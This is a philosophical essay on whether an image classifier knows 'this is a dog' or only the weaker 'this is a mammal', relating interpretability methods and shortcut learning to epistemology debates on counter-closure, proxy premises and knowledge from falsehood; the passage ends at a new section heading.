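# What a neural network knows: the weaker proposition it uses or the stronger one its developers state

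## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numerical connection strengths, which a training process adjusts using examples. Because nobody writes out the rules that the trained network follows, people tend to describe it by what it has apparently learned, using the verb "know". They say, for example, that a language model knows the capital of Germany, or that an image classifier knows that a photograph shows a dog. They use the verb loosely. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, reviewed research on language models and found that in much of it, filling in a blank correctly is enough for a model to count as knowing a fact, even though the same model may put Berlin in one sentence about the German capital and Hamburg in a reworded one.

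Interpretability, the practice of explaining what an AI system does in terms a person can understand, lets researchers compare such claims with what goes on inside the network. Sometimes they find something less specific than the claim. It is then unclear which proposition to ascribe to the network, and whether the network counts as knowing it.

Suppose developers train an image classifier to label photographs "dog" or "not dog". It is nearly always right on the test photographs, and the developers say that it knows "this is a dog". An engineer then looks inside and finds a state that becomes active for dogs and, it seems, just as readily for cats and horses. Whenever this state is active, the classifier answers "dog". The developers could easily have missed this if every "not dog" photograph in their collection happened to show a bird, a fish, a lizard or a household object. A network that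 detected mammals would then score the same as one that detected dogs, and no test on that collection could distinguish them. The engineer suggests that the classifier really has the proposition "this is a mammal".

### Propositions and their strength

A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, and it is either true or false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of Galileo, who believed that the earth moves and might have said so in Italian. An English speaker who agrees with him uses a different sentence for the same proposition. So the claim that the classifier knows "this is a dog" does not require the English word "dog" to be anywhere inside the classifier. The claim does require more than the concept *dog*, which is neither true nor false, unlike "this is a dog" said of a particular photographed thing. Chalmers (2025), in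 *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the concepts *kill* and *humans* could both be active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. LibreTexts' *Basic Logical Concepts* gives the example of a death toll: if riots have killed 30 people, it follows that they have killed more than 20, and not the other way round. When entailment runs in one direction only, the entailing claim is the stronger and the entailed claim the weaker. "This is a dog" is therefore stronger than "this is a mammal", which is stronger than "this is an animal". Some philosophers treat a proposition as the set of possible situations in which it is true, and that gives a compact way to write the relation: S is stronger than W when the situations in which S is true form only a part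 of those in which W is true,

$$S \subsetneq W, \quad \text{and hence} \quad P(S) \le P(W).$$

Strength in this sense is separate from how confidently anyone holds a claim. If anything, a stronger claim warrants less confidence, because it can be wrong in more ways. Heck (2011) concludes that an argument good enough to establish the weaker claim need not be good enough for the stronger. Four legs and external ears, for example, are strong evidence for "mammal" but leave "dog" open. Refuting the weaker claim, however, also refutes the stronger. "Mammal" and "dog" are both false of a photograph of a lizard, while only "dog" is false of a photograph of a cat.

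### Weaker propositions and independent proxies

"This has a furry texture" is not weaker than "this is a dog", because a dog can be hairless, so "dog" does not entail it. It doesn't entail "dog" either, since a fur coat has the same texture. It is an independent proxy that goes together with "dog" in the data. An engineer might well report that the classifier has picked up on something weaker, because "furry texture" sounds less demanding than "dog".

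| Photograph | "dog" | "mammal" | "animal" | "furry texture" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador | true | true | true | true |
| Hairless dog | true | true | true | false |
| Cat | false | true | true | true |
| Lizard | false | false | true | false |
| Fur coat | false | false | false | true |

Because every dog is a mammal, no row has "dog" true and "mammal" false, and no further photograph could add one. The hairless dog, however, already gives a row with "dog" true and "fur texture" false.

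Much of what machine-learning researchers call shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a cue that works in training and fails elsewhere, involves independent proxies. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) repeats a standard example: models that learned to recognize cows from pictures of cows in pastures may fail on cows on beaches. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) reports that vision encoders, which are networks that turn images into numerical summaries, pick up facts such as which camera took a picture. Neither "this stands in a pasture" nor "a certain camera took this" is a less specific way of saying "this is a cow". Such cues probably seem weak because they are easy to detect. *Invisible Shortcuts* also cites findings that networks rely on simple cues even when more informative ones are present, if the informative ones are harder to learn. But a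 cue can be easy to detect without being logically weak.

The field's vocabulary does not help here. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still have no unified formal definition of a shortcut. On one approach, a shortcut is any feature that gives high accuracy on data like the training data and fails when the data shift. In the invented case, both "mammal" and "furry texture" qualify, since "mammal" works perfectly until the data include a cat. On another approach, a shortcut is a feature whose correlation with the label is not causal. "Mammal" fits this definition poorly, because being a mammal is part of what it is to be a dog.

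A more exact definition brings out the difference. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits a predictor's input into a core part and a spurious part. With *y* for the target and ⊥ for statistical independence, the spurious part satisfies

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{in deployment}.$$

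During training, the spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks, and in deployment it does not. Texture or a pasture background can lose all its predictive value when the setting changes, but a weaker proposition, taken on its own, always keeps some. Anything that is not a mammal is not a dog, so P(dog | not mammal) = 0 in any collection of photographs. As long as the collection contains some dogs and some things that are not mammals, learning whether something is a mammal changes the odds that it is a dog.

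A classifier that answers "dog" exactly when it detects a mammal never misses a dog, and its only mistakes are false alarms over other mammals, such as cats. One that answers "dog" exactly when it detects fur misses some dogs as well as giving false alarms. If developers retreat from their original claim of "dog" to "mammal", the new claim is true of every photograph for which the old one was true, whereas a retreat to "furry texture" can replace a true claim with a false one.

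The entailment also means that evidence for the weaker proposition is not by itself evidence against the stronger. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure Principles* states the closure principle as the claim that one knows everything that one knows to follow logically from something else one knows. Under this principle, someone who knows "this is a dog", and knows that dogs are mammals, also knows "this is a mammal". The principle is contested. Suppose a visitor to a zoo believes from an animal's appearance that it is a zebra, which it is. It follows that the animal is not a mule in disguise, yet a disguised mule would have looked the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that anyone who equates knowledge with tracking the truth, as Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick did differently, will probably reject closure for this reason. But nobody in that dispute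 thinks that having the weaker proposition rules out having the stronger. Networks can apparently carry both. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) builds on a finding that language models represent "dog" both by a general feature that separates dogs from everything else and by a set of more specific features for the breeds. An engineer who finds a mammal state in the classifier should therefore keep looking for a dog state.

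Fur may be the wrong proxy to suspect. For some years many researchers believed that convolutional networks, the older standard design for image recognition, are inherently biased towards texture, because of an experiment by Geirhos and colleagues. They combined the shape of one object with the texture of another and recorded which one the network named. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, objected that the hybrid images spread the texture across the background as well as the object, which favoured texture. They instead removed one kind of cue at a time from 800 photographs in 16 categories and measured how much accuracy remained. When they smoothed away texture, a conventionally trained network kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they cut the pictures into a fine grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape, it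 kept 28%. On the shuffled pictures, people kept 76%, and two networks with more modern training kept 62% and 65%. So a present-day dog classifier is more likely to rely on the outline of a snout than on fur. The logical point still holds, because a dog photographed from behind is still a dog even though its snout is hidden.

### The thing known and the basis for it

Suppose further inspection shows that the engineer is right and the mammal state does drive the answer. Two quite different conclusions are still possible, and people move from one to the other without noticing.

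One conclusion is that the classifier knows at most that the photograph shows a mammal. On this view, "dog" is only the name that the developers gave to one of its two outputs, and if that output were renamed "mammal", the classifier's answers about the cats would have been right. The other conclusion is that the classifier does arrive at "this is a dog", on the basis of "this is a mammal". If it knows anything, it then knows the stronger proposition, and the question is whether the basis is good enough to support it.

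The second pattern is familiar from human reasoning. A night guard at a kennel that boards only dogs sees through frosted glass that there is a mammal in one of the cages, and concludes that it is a dog. "Mammal" does not entail "dog", so the guard needs the further fact, which he knows, that every animal in those cages is a dog. For the classifier, the comparable fact is that the only mammals in its training collection were dogs. It is a separate question whether the classifier represents that fact at all or merely benefits from it, and the pattern no longer holds for the images it receives once users send in their own photographs. Philosophers have asked a related question about people who reason from a false stated premise and still seem to gain knowledge.

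The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* says that a belief is based on a reason when someone holds the belief for that reason. A person can have a good reason for a belief without basing the belief on it, and a network could likewise contain accurate information about dogs that never reaches its output. A reason can also help cause a belief without being its basis. In an example of Alvin Plantinga's, someone suddenly sees Sylvia, is so rattled that they spill a cup of tea, and comes to believe that their scalded leg hurts. The belief about Sylvia helped cause the belief about the leg but is no part of the evidence for it.

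Kevin McCain's repair is especially relevant to networks because it resembles a laboratory procedure. Roughly, X causes Y if a change in X would bring a regular change in Y. A set of reasons is the basis of a belief if each reason is an actual and direct cause of the belief, and if the reasons would sustain the belief with every other direct cause removed. Interpretability researchers run a test of the same form when they alter an internal state and watch the output. However, the causes must be direct, so if Sally infers *q* from *p*, and then *t* from *q*, her belief in *t* may depend on *p* but does not have *p* as its basis. In a network with dozens of layers, only the last step before the output would then count as a basis. A looser usage, on which a basis may act through intermediate steps, suits networks better, but it brings back some of the problem Plantinga raised.

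### The usual conditions on knowledge

On the traditional analysis, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), someone knows a proposition if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. The truth condition means that no one can know that a cat is a dog. Belief here means having settled on the proposition, not just finding it fairly likely. The justification condition excludes lucky guesses, such as correctly calling a coin toss. The belief condition is the hardest to apply to machines. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes ascribing beliefs to artificial agents as controversial, and Chalmers suggests working with a broader class of belief-like states that would not require a mind.

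In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that the three conditions are not sufficient. Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, a city he picked at random. Jones has no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, yet hardly anyone would call it knowledge. His conclusion is weaker than the premise behind it, so moving to a weaker proposition does not guarantee knowledge. The same problem can arise without a false premise. The encyclopedia describes a man on a park bench who sees a robot dog that looks exactly like a real one and believes that there is a dog in the field. There is a real dog there, a few feet away and out of sight. Most epistemologists conclude that knowledge also excludes a certain kind of luck. They have not agreed on how to state that condition, and this is part of what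 separates the competing definitions of knowledge.

### Activations, features, probes and interventions

Activations are the numbers that a network's units take on while it processes a particular input, so they change from one input to the next. The weights are the strengths of the connections between units. Training adjusts them, and they stay fixed afterwards.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of possible activations that predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal bearing on it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) observes that the word may refer to a single neuron, a direction in activation space or a node in a circuit. Chalmers treats it as a neutral term, since some features match concepts, some may match propositions, and some match only a tendency in behaviour, such as flattering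 the user. Saying that a network has a "mammal feature" therefore does not by itself ascribe to it the proposition "this is a mammal".

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a piece of information from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the network may not use it.

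An intervention is a change a researcher makes to an internal state to see how the output changes. If suppressing the mammal state on a photograph of a Labrador changes the answer from "dog" to "not dog", the answer depends on that state.

### The order of work

The first step is to list the candidates, which should include independent proxies as well as weaker propositions, since no test can pick out a candidate that nobody thought of. The second is to adopt a view about what fixes content, that is, what makes an internal state about one thing and not another. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) explains why this view is needed at the outset. Many intermediate stages, such as the pattern of reflected light, lie between a dog and the neural activity it causes, and the causal chain does not determine which of them the activity represents. Without a principle for choosing, a probe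 taken to detect "mammal" might equally be detecting an arrangement of pixels.

Once researchers have a principle, they can test whether the state carries the information and whether the network uses it. They can then separate the remaining candidates with discriminating inputs, on which one candidate is true and another false, such as a photograph of a cat for "dog" and "mammal". Questions about belief and knowledge come last, because nobody can check whether a belief is true or well supported before settling what the belief is. When shown the cat, for example, the classifier is right if its state means "mammal" but wrong if it means "dog".

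## When people are credited with a weaker premise

By replacing "dog" with "mammal", the engineer gives the classifier less credit than its developers did. Philosophers make the same kind of replacement with people, though usually to give them more credit. When someone reasons from a mistaken premise and still seems to know the conclusion, philosophers explain this by saying that the person relied instead on a weaker, true premise.

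The explanation is a defence of a principle called counter-closure. Ball and Blome-Tillmann, in *Counter Closure and Knowledge despite Falsehood*, state it this way: if someone knows a conclusion, and believes it solely because they competently deduced it from certain premises, then they know each of those premises. This reverses the closure principle, which goes from knowledge of the premises to knowledge of the conclusion. The word "solely" is needed because someone with a second, independent reason for the conclusion might know it however bad the first reason was. Federico Luzzi's version, which Borchert, Comesaña and Kearl use in *Knowledge from Blindspots*, also requires the person to know that the premise entails the conclusion. Montminy (2014), in *Knowledge Despite Falsehood*, wants the principle to cover premises that only make a conclusion likely.

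Ball and Blome-Tillmann derive counter-closure from the view that only what a person knows can justify their other beliefs. Knowing a conclusion requires a justified belief in it. If that belief rests on a single premise, the premise has to justify it, and on this view it can do so only if the person knows the premise. Philosophers who think that a reasonable but false belief can also justify other beliefs will reject the derivation. They may still find the principle plausible, since reasoning seems to pass knowledge along rather than create it.

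Because knowledge requires truth, one clear case of knowledge deduced solely from a false premise would refute counter-closure.

### The handouts and the Ford

Ted Warfield proposed such a case in 2005. He carefully counts the people at his talk, gets 53, and concludes that his 100 copies of a handout are enough. There are actually 52 people, because one of them changed seats during the count and he counted that person twice. Most philosophers who discuss the case agree that he knows he has enough copies. Azzouni (2024), in *Blur and Knowledge from Falsehood*, reverses the numbers, so that the speaker counts 52 but 53 people are present because someone came in late. The direction of the error makes no difference, because 100 copies are enough either way.

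Azzouni compares this with Keith Lehrer's version of Gettier's Ford case. In it, Smith has good reason to believe that Nogot, who works in his office, owns a Ford, and he infers that someone in the office owns one. Nogot does not own one but, unknown to Smith, another colleague named Havit does. Smith's conclusion is true but, as in Gettier's original, he does not know it.

Warfield and Smith each have a justified but false belief and validly infer something weaker, which turns out to be true. So the weakness of the inferred claim cannot explain why only Warfield knows his conclusion.

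If Warfield learns that there are not exactly 53 people in the room, he still has good reason to think that he has enough copies, but if Smith learns that Nogot has no Ford, he has no reason left to believe his conclusion. The difference comes from their evidence. Warfield's count was a poor way to find the exact number of people but a good way to find out whether there were more than 100, since to count only 53 of more than 100 people, he would have had to overlook at least 48. Smith's conclusion is true only because Havit has a Ford, and his evidence about Nogot's car gives him no reason to believe that.

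People can also infer a conclusion that could not easily be wrong from a premise that is true only by luck. *Defeating Luzzi's dilemma* discusses Luzzi's example of Ingrid, who notices that the television is on and infers that her flatmate Humphrey is in the lounge, and therefore in the house. Humphrey goes to his room whenever football comes on, which during the World Cup is almost always, so she is right about the lounge only by luck. But he is agoraphobic and hardly ever goes out, so she could not easily be wrong about the house. Luzzi argues that anyone who accepts that knowledge can be inferred from a false premise should accept that it can also be inferred from one that is true by luck. Similarly, a classifier could be right only by luck that a photograph shows a dog, when it could not easily have been wrong that it shows an animal.

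### The proxy premise reply

Defenders of counter-closure usually agree that Warfield knows he has enough copies, but they deny that he knows it from the premise "there are 53 people here". They say he relies on "there are about 53 people here", which he knows to be true. Philosophers call this a proxy premise, though it is weaker in the strict sense than the original premise, not independent of it.

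Montminy treats the proxy as a dispositional belief, one the person would affirm without hesitation even though it has never crossed their mind. Most people believe in this sense that the Amazon rainforest has more than 57 trees. Montminy uses another of Warfield's examples, in which Ted looks at his expensive watch, reads 2:58, and concludes that he is not late for a meeting at 7. The time is really 2:56. According to Montminy, Ted knows that he is not late because he also dispositionally believes that it is about 3 o'clock.

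Ball and Blome-Tillmann make the bolder psychological claim that the proxy is a tacit belief, an actual unconscious state that causes other beliefs. Warfield knows that his count came out at 53. On their account, he then forms an explicit belief that there are exactly 53 people and a tacit belief that there are 53 give or take a few. Only the tacit belief leads to his conclusion about the handouts.

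Warfield had anticipated replies of this kind and thought they failed. He imagines seeing what looks like a dog in a yard and concluding that there is an animal there. The dog is a toy, but there is a squirrel behind the brush. "There is a dog or a squirrel in the yard" is true, it follows from what he believes, and his evidence supports it, so it looks like a good proxy. But he still doesn't know that there is an animal in the yard.

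Montminy, like Ball and Blome-Tillmann, answers that a proxy has to be something the person knows, and Warfield does not know that there is a dog or a squirrel in the yard. This is surely right, but it means the proxy explains less. Montminy says that the claim to know the proxy is just as plausible as the claim to know the conclusion. If so, we cannot use the proxy to establish that someone knows the conclusion. It also means that an engineer who finds a true, weaker proposition that a network could have relied on has not yet shown that the network relied on it, let alone that it knew anything by doing so.

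### Which proxy, and did it do any work?

"About 53" is vague, and there are many ways to make it precise. Let *n* be the number of people in the room. Warfield's stated premise is *n* = 53 and his conclusion is *n* ≤ 100. The candidates include every proposition of the form

$$W_k:\ |n-53|\le k .$$

With 52 people present, "53, give or take *k*" is true whenever *k* is at least 1, and it guarantees the conclusion whenever *k* is at most 47. So there are 47 candidates of this form alone. Montminy says the choice does not matter, because the person dispositionally believes all of them. That may be good enough for deciding whether Warfield knows he has enough copies, but it doesn't tell us what his premise was. The candidates are not interchangeable, because if he learned that his counts are sometimes off by 20, he would have to give up "53, give or take 5" but could keep "53, give or take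 40".

There is also no natural place to stop weakening the premise. Only an upper limit matters here, so the proxy could be "at most 60 people", "at most 80" or "at most 100", and the last of these is the conclusion itself. The weakest premise that entails a conclusion is always that conclusion, so anyone who looks for the weakest adequate proxy will have Warfield inferring the conclusion from itself. Montminy accepts in a note that the proxy and the conclusion could be the same proposition, with the person drawing it directly from the evidence of the watch. This is consistent, but it removes the intermediate premise that the proxy was supposed to be.

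The same would happen with a network. Suppose a wildlife camera uses the dog classifier only to discard pictures with no animal in them. The weakest proposition that would explain the camera's success is "this is an animal", which repeats the camera's result. An engineer who always ascribed the weakest adequate proposition would learn nothing about how the network produced that result.

It is also uncertain whether people hold the proxy beliefs at all. Hofmann and Kohl (2025), in *No Knowledge from Falsehood but from Reflective Knowledge*, point out that the answer depends on what a belief is. Warfield probably believes that there are about 53 people if ascribing beliefs means making the best sense of what someone does, but he may not if a belief has to be a definite representation in the mind. Ball and Blome-Tillmann's later chapter, *Inferential Knowledge, Counter Closure, and Cognition*,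 cites a broad consensus among psychologists that people reason unconsciously. That makes a tacit belief possible, but it is not evidence that Warfield relied on this particular one during his talk.

Branden Fitelson tried to describe a person without the proxy belief. This person trusts his watch completely and forms only exact beliefs when he looks at it. He forms approximate beliefs only from a less reliable clock outside the window. Ball and Blome-Tillmann reply that it is hard to make sense of someone who believes that it is exactly 2:56 but does not believe that it is approximately 2:56. They add that such a person, if he existed, would not know that he was on time. In a note they suggest that an artificial intelligence might have beliefs encoded in this way. On their view, a machine that stored "53" but no approximate number would not know that 100 copies were enough, even if it always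 answered as Warfield does.

Ball and Blome-Tillmann change the story to argue that Warfield relies on the tacit belief. Someone who has counted the audience fifteen times, getting 52 each time, tells Warfield that there are certainly not 53 people. He would not start to worry about his handouts, and they infer that his confidence never rested on the number 53. They contrast him with Bill, who wonders whether to take a winter coat to Toronto, where the average low is minus 5 degrees Celsius. Bill misremembers how to convert this to Fahrenheit and also mistypes the numbers, and the errors happen to give him 18 degrees. He rightly concludes that he needs the coat. With the wrong formula alone, he would have got 49 and left it at home. Bill's conclusion does depend on the false number, and he does not know that he needs the coat.

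The contrast is persuasive, but the changed handout story shows only what would keep Warfield's belief in place after the correction. He might have reasoned from 53 at first and thought of "about 53" only when he learned of his mistake. Peter Klein describes the cases in roughly this way. He holds that the person did not reason from the true proposition but could have, and that this is why the false premise can yield knowledge. Asking what would happen without the false belief does not show whether the person used the true proposition or only had it available. Engineers face the same difficulty when they disable part of a network and the answer stays the same, since the part may have been idle or another part may have taken over.

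Luzzi has raised several objections to the proxy reply. He argues that "about 53" is itself based on "exactly 53", so the reasoning would still depend on a falsehood. Ball and Blome-Tillmann answer that "about 53" is based directly on the result of the count. Luzzi also imagines someone who has just learned in a logic class that an exact claim entails the approximate one, and deliberately deduces "it is approximately 2:58" from "it is exactly 2:58". Ball and Blome-Tillmann reply that even this person would keep the approximate belief after learning that the exact one was false, so the reading on the watch must be supporting it.

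Another of Luzzi's cases concerns beliefs that are available but not in use. Suppose it takes *n* red balls in a row, drawn from a bag and put back, before anyone can know that the next will be red. Sam draws *n* − 1 red balls in a row, but has momentarily forgotten that a colleague drew a red ball from the same bag that morning. She could easily put the two facts together, but she hasn't, so she does not know that the next ball will be red. This is a problem for any account on which a belief can serve as a premise merely because the person is ready to form it. Ball and Blome-Tillmann avoid the problem because they count only beliefs the person is actually using.

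Baggio, in *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems*, discusses another of Luzzi's objections. If Ted's watch had been exactly right, everyone would have said that he reasoned from the exact time, and it would be odd if the watch running two minutes fast could change which premise he used. Defenders of the proxy could reply that he uses the approximate premise in both cases. That reply implies that people hardly ever reason from the precise claims they state when a rougher one would do, which is a large claim to make about human thinking in order to save one principle.

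Some cases have no proxy separate from the conclusion. Borchert and colleagues imagine that a lecturer convinces Rhys that "there is an external world but I do not know it", from which Rhys deduces that there is an external world. They hold that he then knows the conclusion, which makes the premise false. Its falsity is essential to his knowledge, because if the premise were true, he would not know that there is an external world. Lee, in *Reconsidering the Alleged Cases of Knowledge from Falsehood*, sets aside arguments in which only the true part of a false premise supports the conclusion, and Rhys's argument may be one of these. But the true part of his premise is the same as his conclusion, so the proxy is again the conclusion itself.

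In his own argument, Lee grants that the false premise is indispensable in Warfield's case but denies that such reasoning could yield knowledge. He says that a valid argument with a false premise does not make its conclusion any more likely. That is true of the argument by itself. For example, "phlogiston exists, so there are some falsehoods in modern chemistry" is valid and gives its conclusion no support. But Warfield's premise came from a count, and a count of 53 makes it very likely that fewer than 100 people are present, even if 53 is wrong.

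### Reasoning from the count itself

Hofmann and Kohl therefore drop the proxy and start from the count. They say Warfield knows that his counting procedure gave 53 and that it is accurate to within about 5 in these conditions. It follows that there are fewer than 100 people in the room. Both premises are true, and neither is a belief about roughly how many people there are.

Montminy's watch example illustrates why it matters whether someone knows the margin of error. Suppose Ted wakes from a nap with no clue to the time except his watch, which sets itself by radio signals from an atomic clock. If he knows that the watch is at worst slightly off, then after learning that it is not exactly 2:58, he still has good reason to think it is about 3 o'clock. If he has no idea what the watch does when the signal fails, he no longer has good reason to think so, and Montminy says that in this case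 Ted never knew he was on time.

Neither "my count came out at 53" nor "there are 53 people here" entails the other, since someone could count 52 people when there are 53, or 53 when there are 52. The proposition about the count is therefore an independent proxy, in the terms used for the classifier, rather than a weaker version of the proposition about the people. Hofmann and Kohl thus preserve counter-closure by replacing a premise about the room with one about the measurement.

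Their account faces the same objection they raise against the proxy account, that the beliefs it requires may not exist. It requires a belief about the accuracy of one's own counting, which is, if anything, more sophisticated than a belief that there are about 53 people. A scientist taking readings could plausibly have such a belief, but a child counting chairs is less likely to. For the classifier, which is not one of their examples, the account would require something like "the dog detector is active" together with "it is rarely active without a dog". It is obvious where a network that sorts photographs would represent the first of these, but not where it would represent the second.

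Hofmann and Kohl limit the account to measurements. Suppose someone judges by eye that a 120-inch tree is between 90 and 110 inches tall. Here Hofmann and Kohl again appeal to a weaker belief. The person can know that the tree is under 200 inches tall if they also believe, for example, that it is between 70 and 130 inches.

### What people say about such cases

Much of this dispute takes for granted that people like Warfield know their conclusions. In *Knowledge From Falsehood*, Turri tested whether people outside philosophy agree. He recruited 240 adults in the United States online and gave each of them one story. In one, Michelle opens a birthday present, takes the animal inside for a baby gerbil, and says that gerbils are rodents, so it is a rodent. Depending on the version, the animal is a gerbil, a baby mouse (also a rodent) or a pygmy possum (not a rodent). In the other story, Michael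 sees a photograph of an actress in a dress that looks blue and concludes that it is not red. The dress is actually blue, green or red, depending on the version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the character knew the premise and that the character knew the conclusion.

| Story | What is true | Average for "knows the premise" | Average for "knows the conclusion" |
|---|---|---|---|
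| Gerbil | premise and conclusion | 6.21 | 5.97 |
| Gerbil | conclusion only | 2.93 | 5.57 |
| Gerbil | neither | 2.87 | 3.28 |
| Dress | premise and conclusion | 6.10 | 6.31 |
| Dress | conclusion only | 3.48 | 6.08 |
| Dress | neither | 3.72 | 2.95 |

When only the conclusion was true, participants denied that the character knew the premise but agreed that the character knew the conclusion. Across the two stories, they credited the character with knowing the conclusion about as readily as when the premise was also true. They also rated the false premise as false, so they had not just accepted it as close enough to the truth. In a pilot study with 80 other people, participants agreed that Michelle thinks the animal is a rodent because she thinks it is a gerbil (average rating 5.23). The matching statement about Michael averaged 6.20.

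This is good evidence that people ordinarily speak of knowledge in such cases. It is weaker evidence that the knowledge comes from the false premise. Nobody asked the participants whether Michelle also believed something weaker, such as that the animal was a small rodent. Turri accepts that the participants may have had a second line of reasoning in mind. The gerbil story has the same structure as a case in which a classifier labels a cat "dog" and leads someone to conclude that the picture shows a mammal. But the participants were judging a person, and they could easily imagine her having other beliefs about the animal.

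### Networks trained on blurred pictures

Azzouni brings neural networks into the dispute. Convolutional networks trained on sharp photographs can fail badly on blurry or noisy ones that people recognize easily. Pramod, Katti and Arun (2022) trained networks on pictures that grow blurrier away from the point of focus, as human vision does. Azzouni reports that these networks did better than networks trained on sharp pictures and networks trained with more or less blur than the human eye produces. Jang and Tong (2024) also found that training on blur made networks behave more like people. Their networks coped with degraded pictures and responded to informative parts of an object, such as a dog's head or the cap of a bottle. Azzouni gives no accuracy figures for either study, so his account supports the claim that blur helps but doesn't show how much.

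Why blurring helps is partly guesswork. Pramod and colleagues suggest that blurring the background prevents false alarms, since a network is less likely to mistake a blurred fire hydrant for a person. Azzouni adds that blur removes texture more than shape and so makes networks rely more on shape. Experiments by Burgert and colleagues count against part of this explanation, because the conventionally trained network they tested already lost far more accuracy from scrambled shapes than from smoothed textures.

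Azzouni holds that blur is misinformation about the scene, and that without it neither people nor networks could recognize certain things. He concludes that people have some knowledge because of a falsehood, and not just in spite of one.

Azzouni explains why some errors do no harm by treating a method applied with mistakes as a different method. A speaker who misses latecomers is "qcounting" rather than counting. If qcounting is reliable enough for the question at hand, it gives knowledge whenever its answer is true, and Azzouni then says it falls within the resilience threshold of counting. The threshold depends on the question, since missing one person matters with 52 copies but not with 100. It also depends on the method. In long multiplication, 176 × 234 is 704 + 5,280 + 35,200, or 41,184. A pupil who forgets to add the zeros gets 704 + 528 + 352, or 1,584, which is useless even for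 deciding whether the answer is above 20,000. In the Ford case, Smith infers something weaker from something that may be false, and Azzouni says this method is not reliable under any description.

That last claim is doubtful. The resilience threshold separates the two cases only because Azzouni describes Smith's method much more broadly than Warfield's. Warfield also infers something weaker from something that may be false, so on that broad description their methods are the same. If Smith's method is described as narrowly as Azzouni describes the counting, it is to conclude that someone in the office owns a Ford because a colleague appears to own one, and this would usually give the right answer.

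Azzouni's blur argument also challenges a broader claim than Warfield's does, namely that knowledge can come only from knowledge. His clearest examples involve no reasoning. A person without their glasses sees a distorted shape hop past and immediately knows that it is a rabbit. Counter-closure is about conclusions that someone deduces from premises, so it could be true even if Azzouni is right about the rabbit.

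The argument then depends on whether blur is a falsehood. Azzouni grants that peripheral blur is physiologically a loss of information, but he calls it misinformation because of how things look to the viewer. A patterned wall seen through watery eyes looks just like a wall painted with a smeared pattern and seen through clear eyes. He argues more generally that missing information never looks like something missing. The eye's blind spot, for instance, does not look like a hole in the world. But he also says that people notice peripheral blur only with some trick, such as trying to identify a playing card held at the edge of their vision. If so, the edges of a scene do not look smeared to them, and the comparison with watery eyes does not obviously apply to the kind of blur used in the experiments.

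Azzouni describes the blur in the networks' training pictures as misinformation too. But his reason concerns what a viewer experiences, and he does not argue that an image classifier experiences anything. Whether a state inside the network misrepresents the scene is a further question, and what follows extends his discussion.

Blurring replaces the brightness at each point with an average over the surrounding points. If *I*(*y*) is the brightness of the sharp picture at point *y*, the blurred brightness at point *x* is

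$$b(x)=\sum_y w_x(y)\,I(y),\qquad \sum_y w_x(y)=1,$$

where the weights *w* spread over a wider area towards the edges. The full pattern of brightness around a point settles what the average is, but many different patterns have the same average. So "the average brightness here is *b*" is strictly weaker than a full description of the pattern, and it is true. "There is a smooth surface of brightness *b* here" is a different proposition, and if the wall is finely patterned it is false. The same number in the network could stand for either. If it stands for the average, the network is using a weaker truth, and no falsehood is involved.

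Azzouni's painted wall suggests a test. Researchers could take a network trained on pictures that are sharp in the middle and blurred at the edges, and show it the same smooth patch in both places. A smooth patch indicates a smooth surface in the middle, but could be almost anything at the edge. If the network's later layers treat the patch as evidence of a smooth surface in both places, for example by counting it against fur, then the network is acting on something that is often false. If they do so only in the middle, the network is treating blur as missing detail. Researchers would also have to change the relevant state directly to check that the final answer depends on it. Convolutional networks apply the same filters all over a picture, so a difference between middle and edge would probably appear only in later layers. Accuracy scores can't distinguish the two cases, because a network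 could do equally well either way.

How a network learned is also different from what a particular answer rests on. Blurred pictures may have shaped the network's connections during training, but a sharp photograph it receives later contains no blur for its answer to rest on. Misleading training pictures would not make the basis of that answer false. Until someone looks inside such a network, it is safer to describe it as using a weaker truth, since that doesn't assume the network treats a blurred patch as a smooth surface.

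### Learning from a system that may know nothing

Counter-closure also has a version for testimony, which Baggio applies to AI. If someone knows something solely because another person told them, the other person knows it too. If AI systems know nothing, it seems that nobody can know anything solely because an AI system told them.

Baggio rejects this, arguing that a source can give others knowledge without having the corresponding mental states. He adapts a case of Jennifer Lackey's in which a science teacher, Lilith, prepares a seminar on climate change from good sources and teaches it accurately, although she privately denies that human activity is warming the planet. Lilith does not believe what she says, so on the usual analysis she does not know it, but her students seem to learn it from her. The case shows that listeners can gain knowledge from a speaker who does not believe what she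 says, but applying it to AI requires further argument, because Lilith understands her sources and chooses to report them faithfully.

The word "solely" offers another way to avoid the problem without giving up counter-closure. Hofmann and Kohl mention someone who counts people with a machine. That person needs to know what number the machine gave and how far off it tends to be, but the machine doesn't need to know anything. Someone using the dog classifier can reason the same way, from "it answered 'dog'" and "it is rarely wrong on photographs like this one". The testimony principle would still be a problem for someone who believes a chatbot without having any idea how often it is right.

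The second of those premises can fail too. If the classifier really responds to mammals, it will be wrong about nearly every cat, even if it has a good record on the developers' photographs. A user who relies on that record to classify a picture of a cat is reasoning from a false premise, and "about right" can't serve as a proxy.

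## What fixes the content of an internal state

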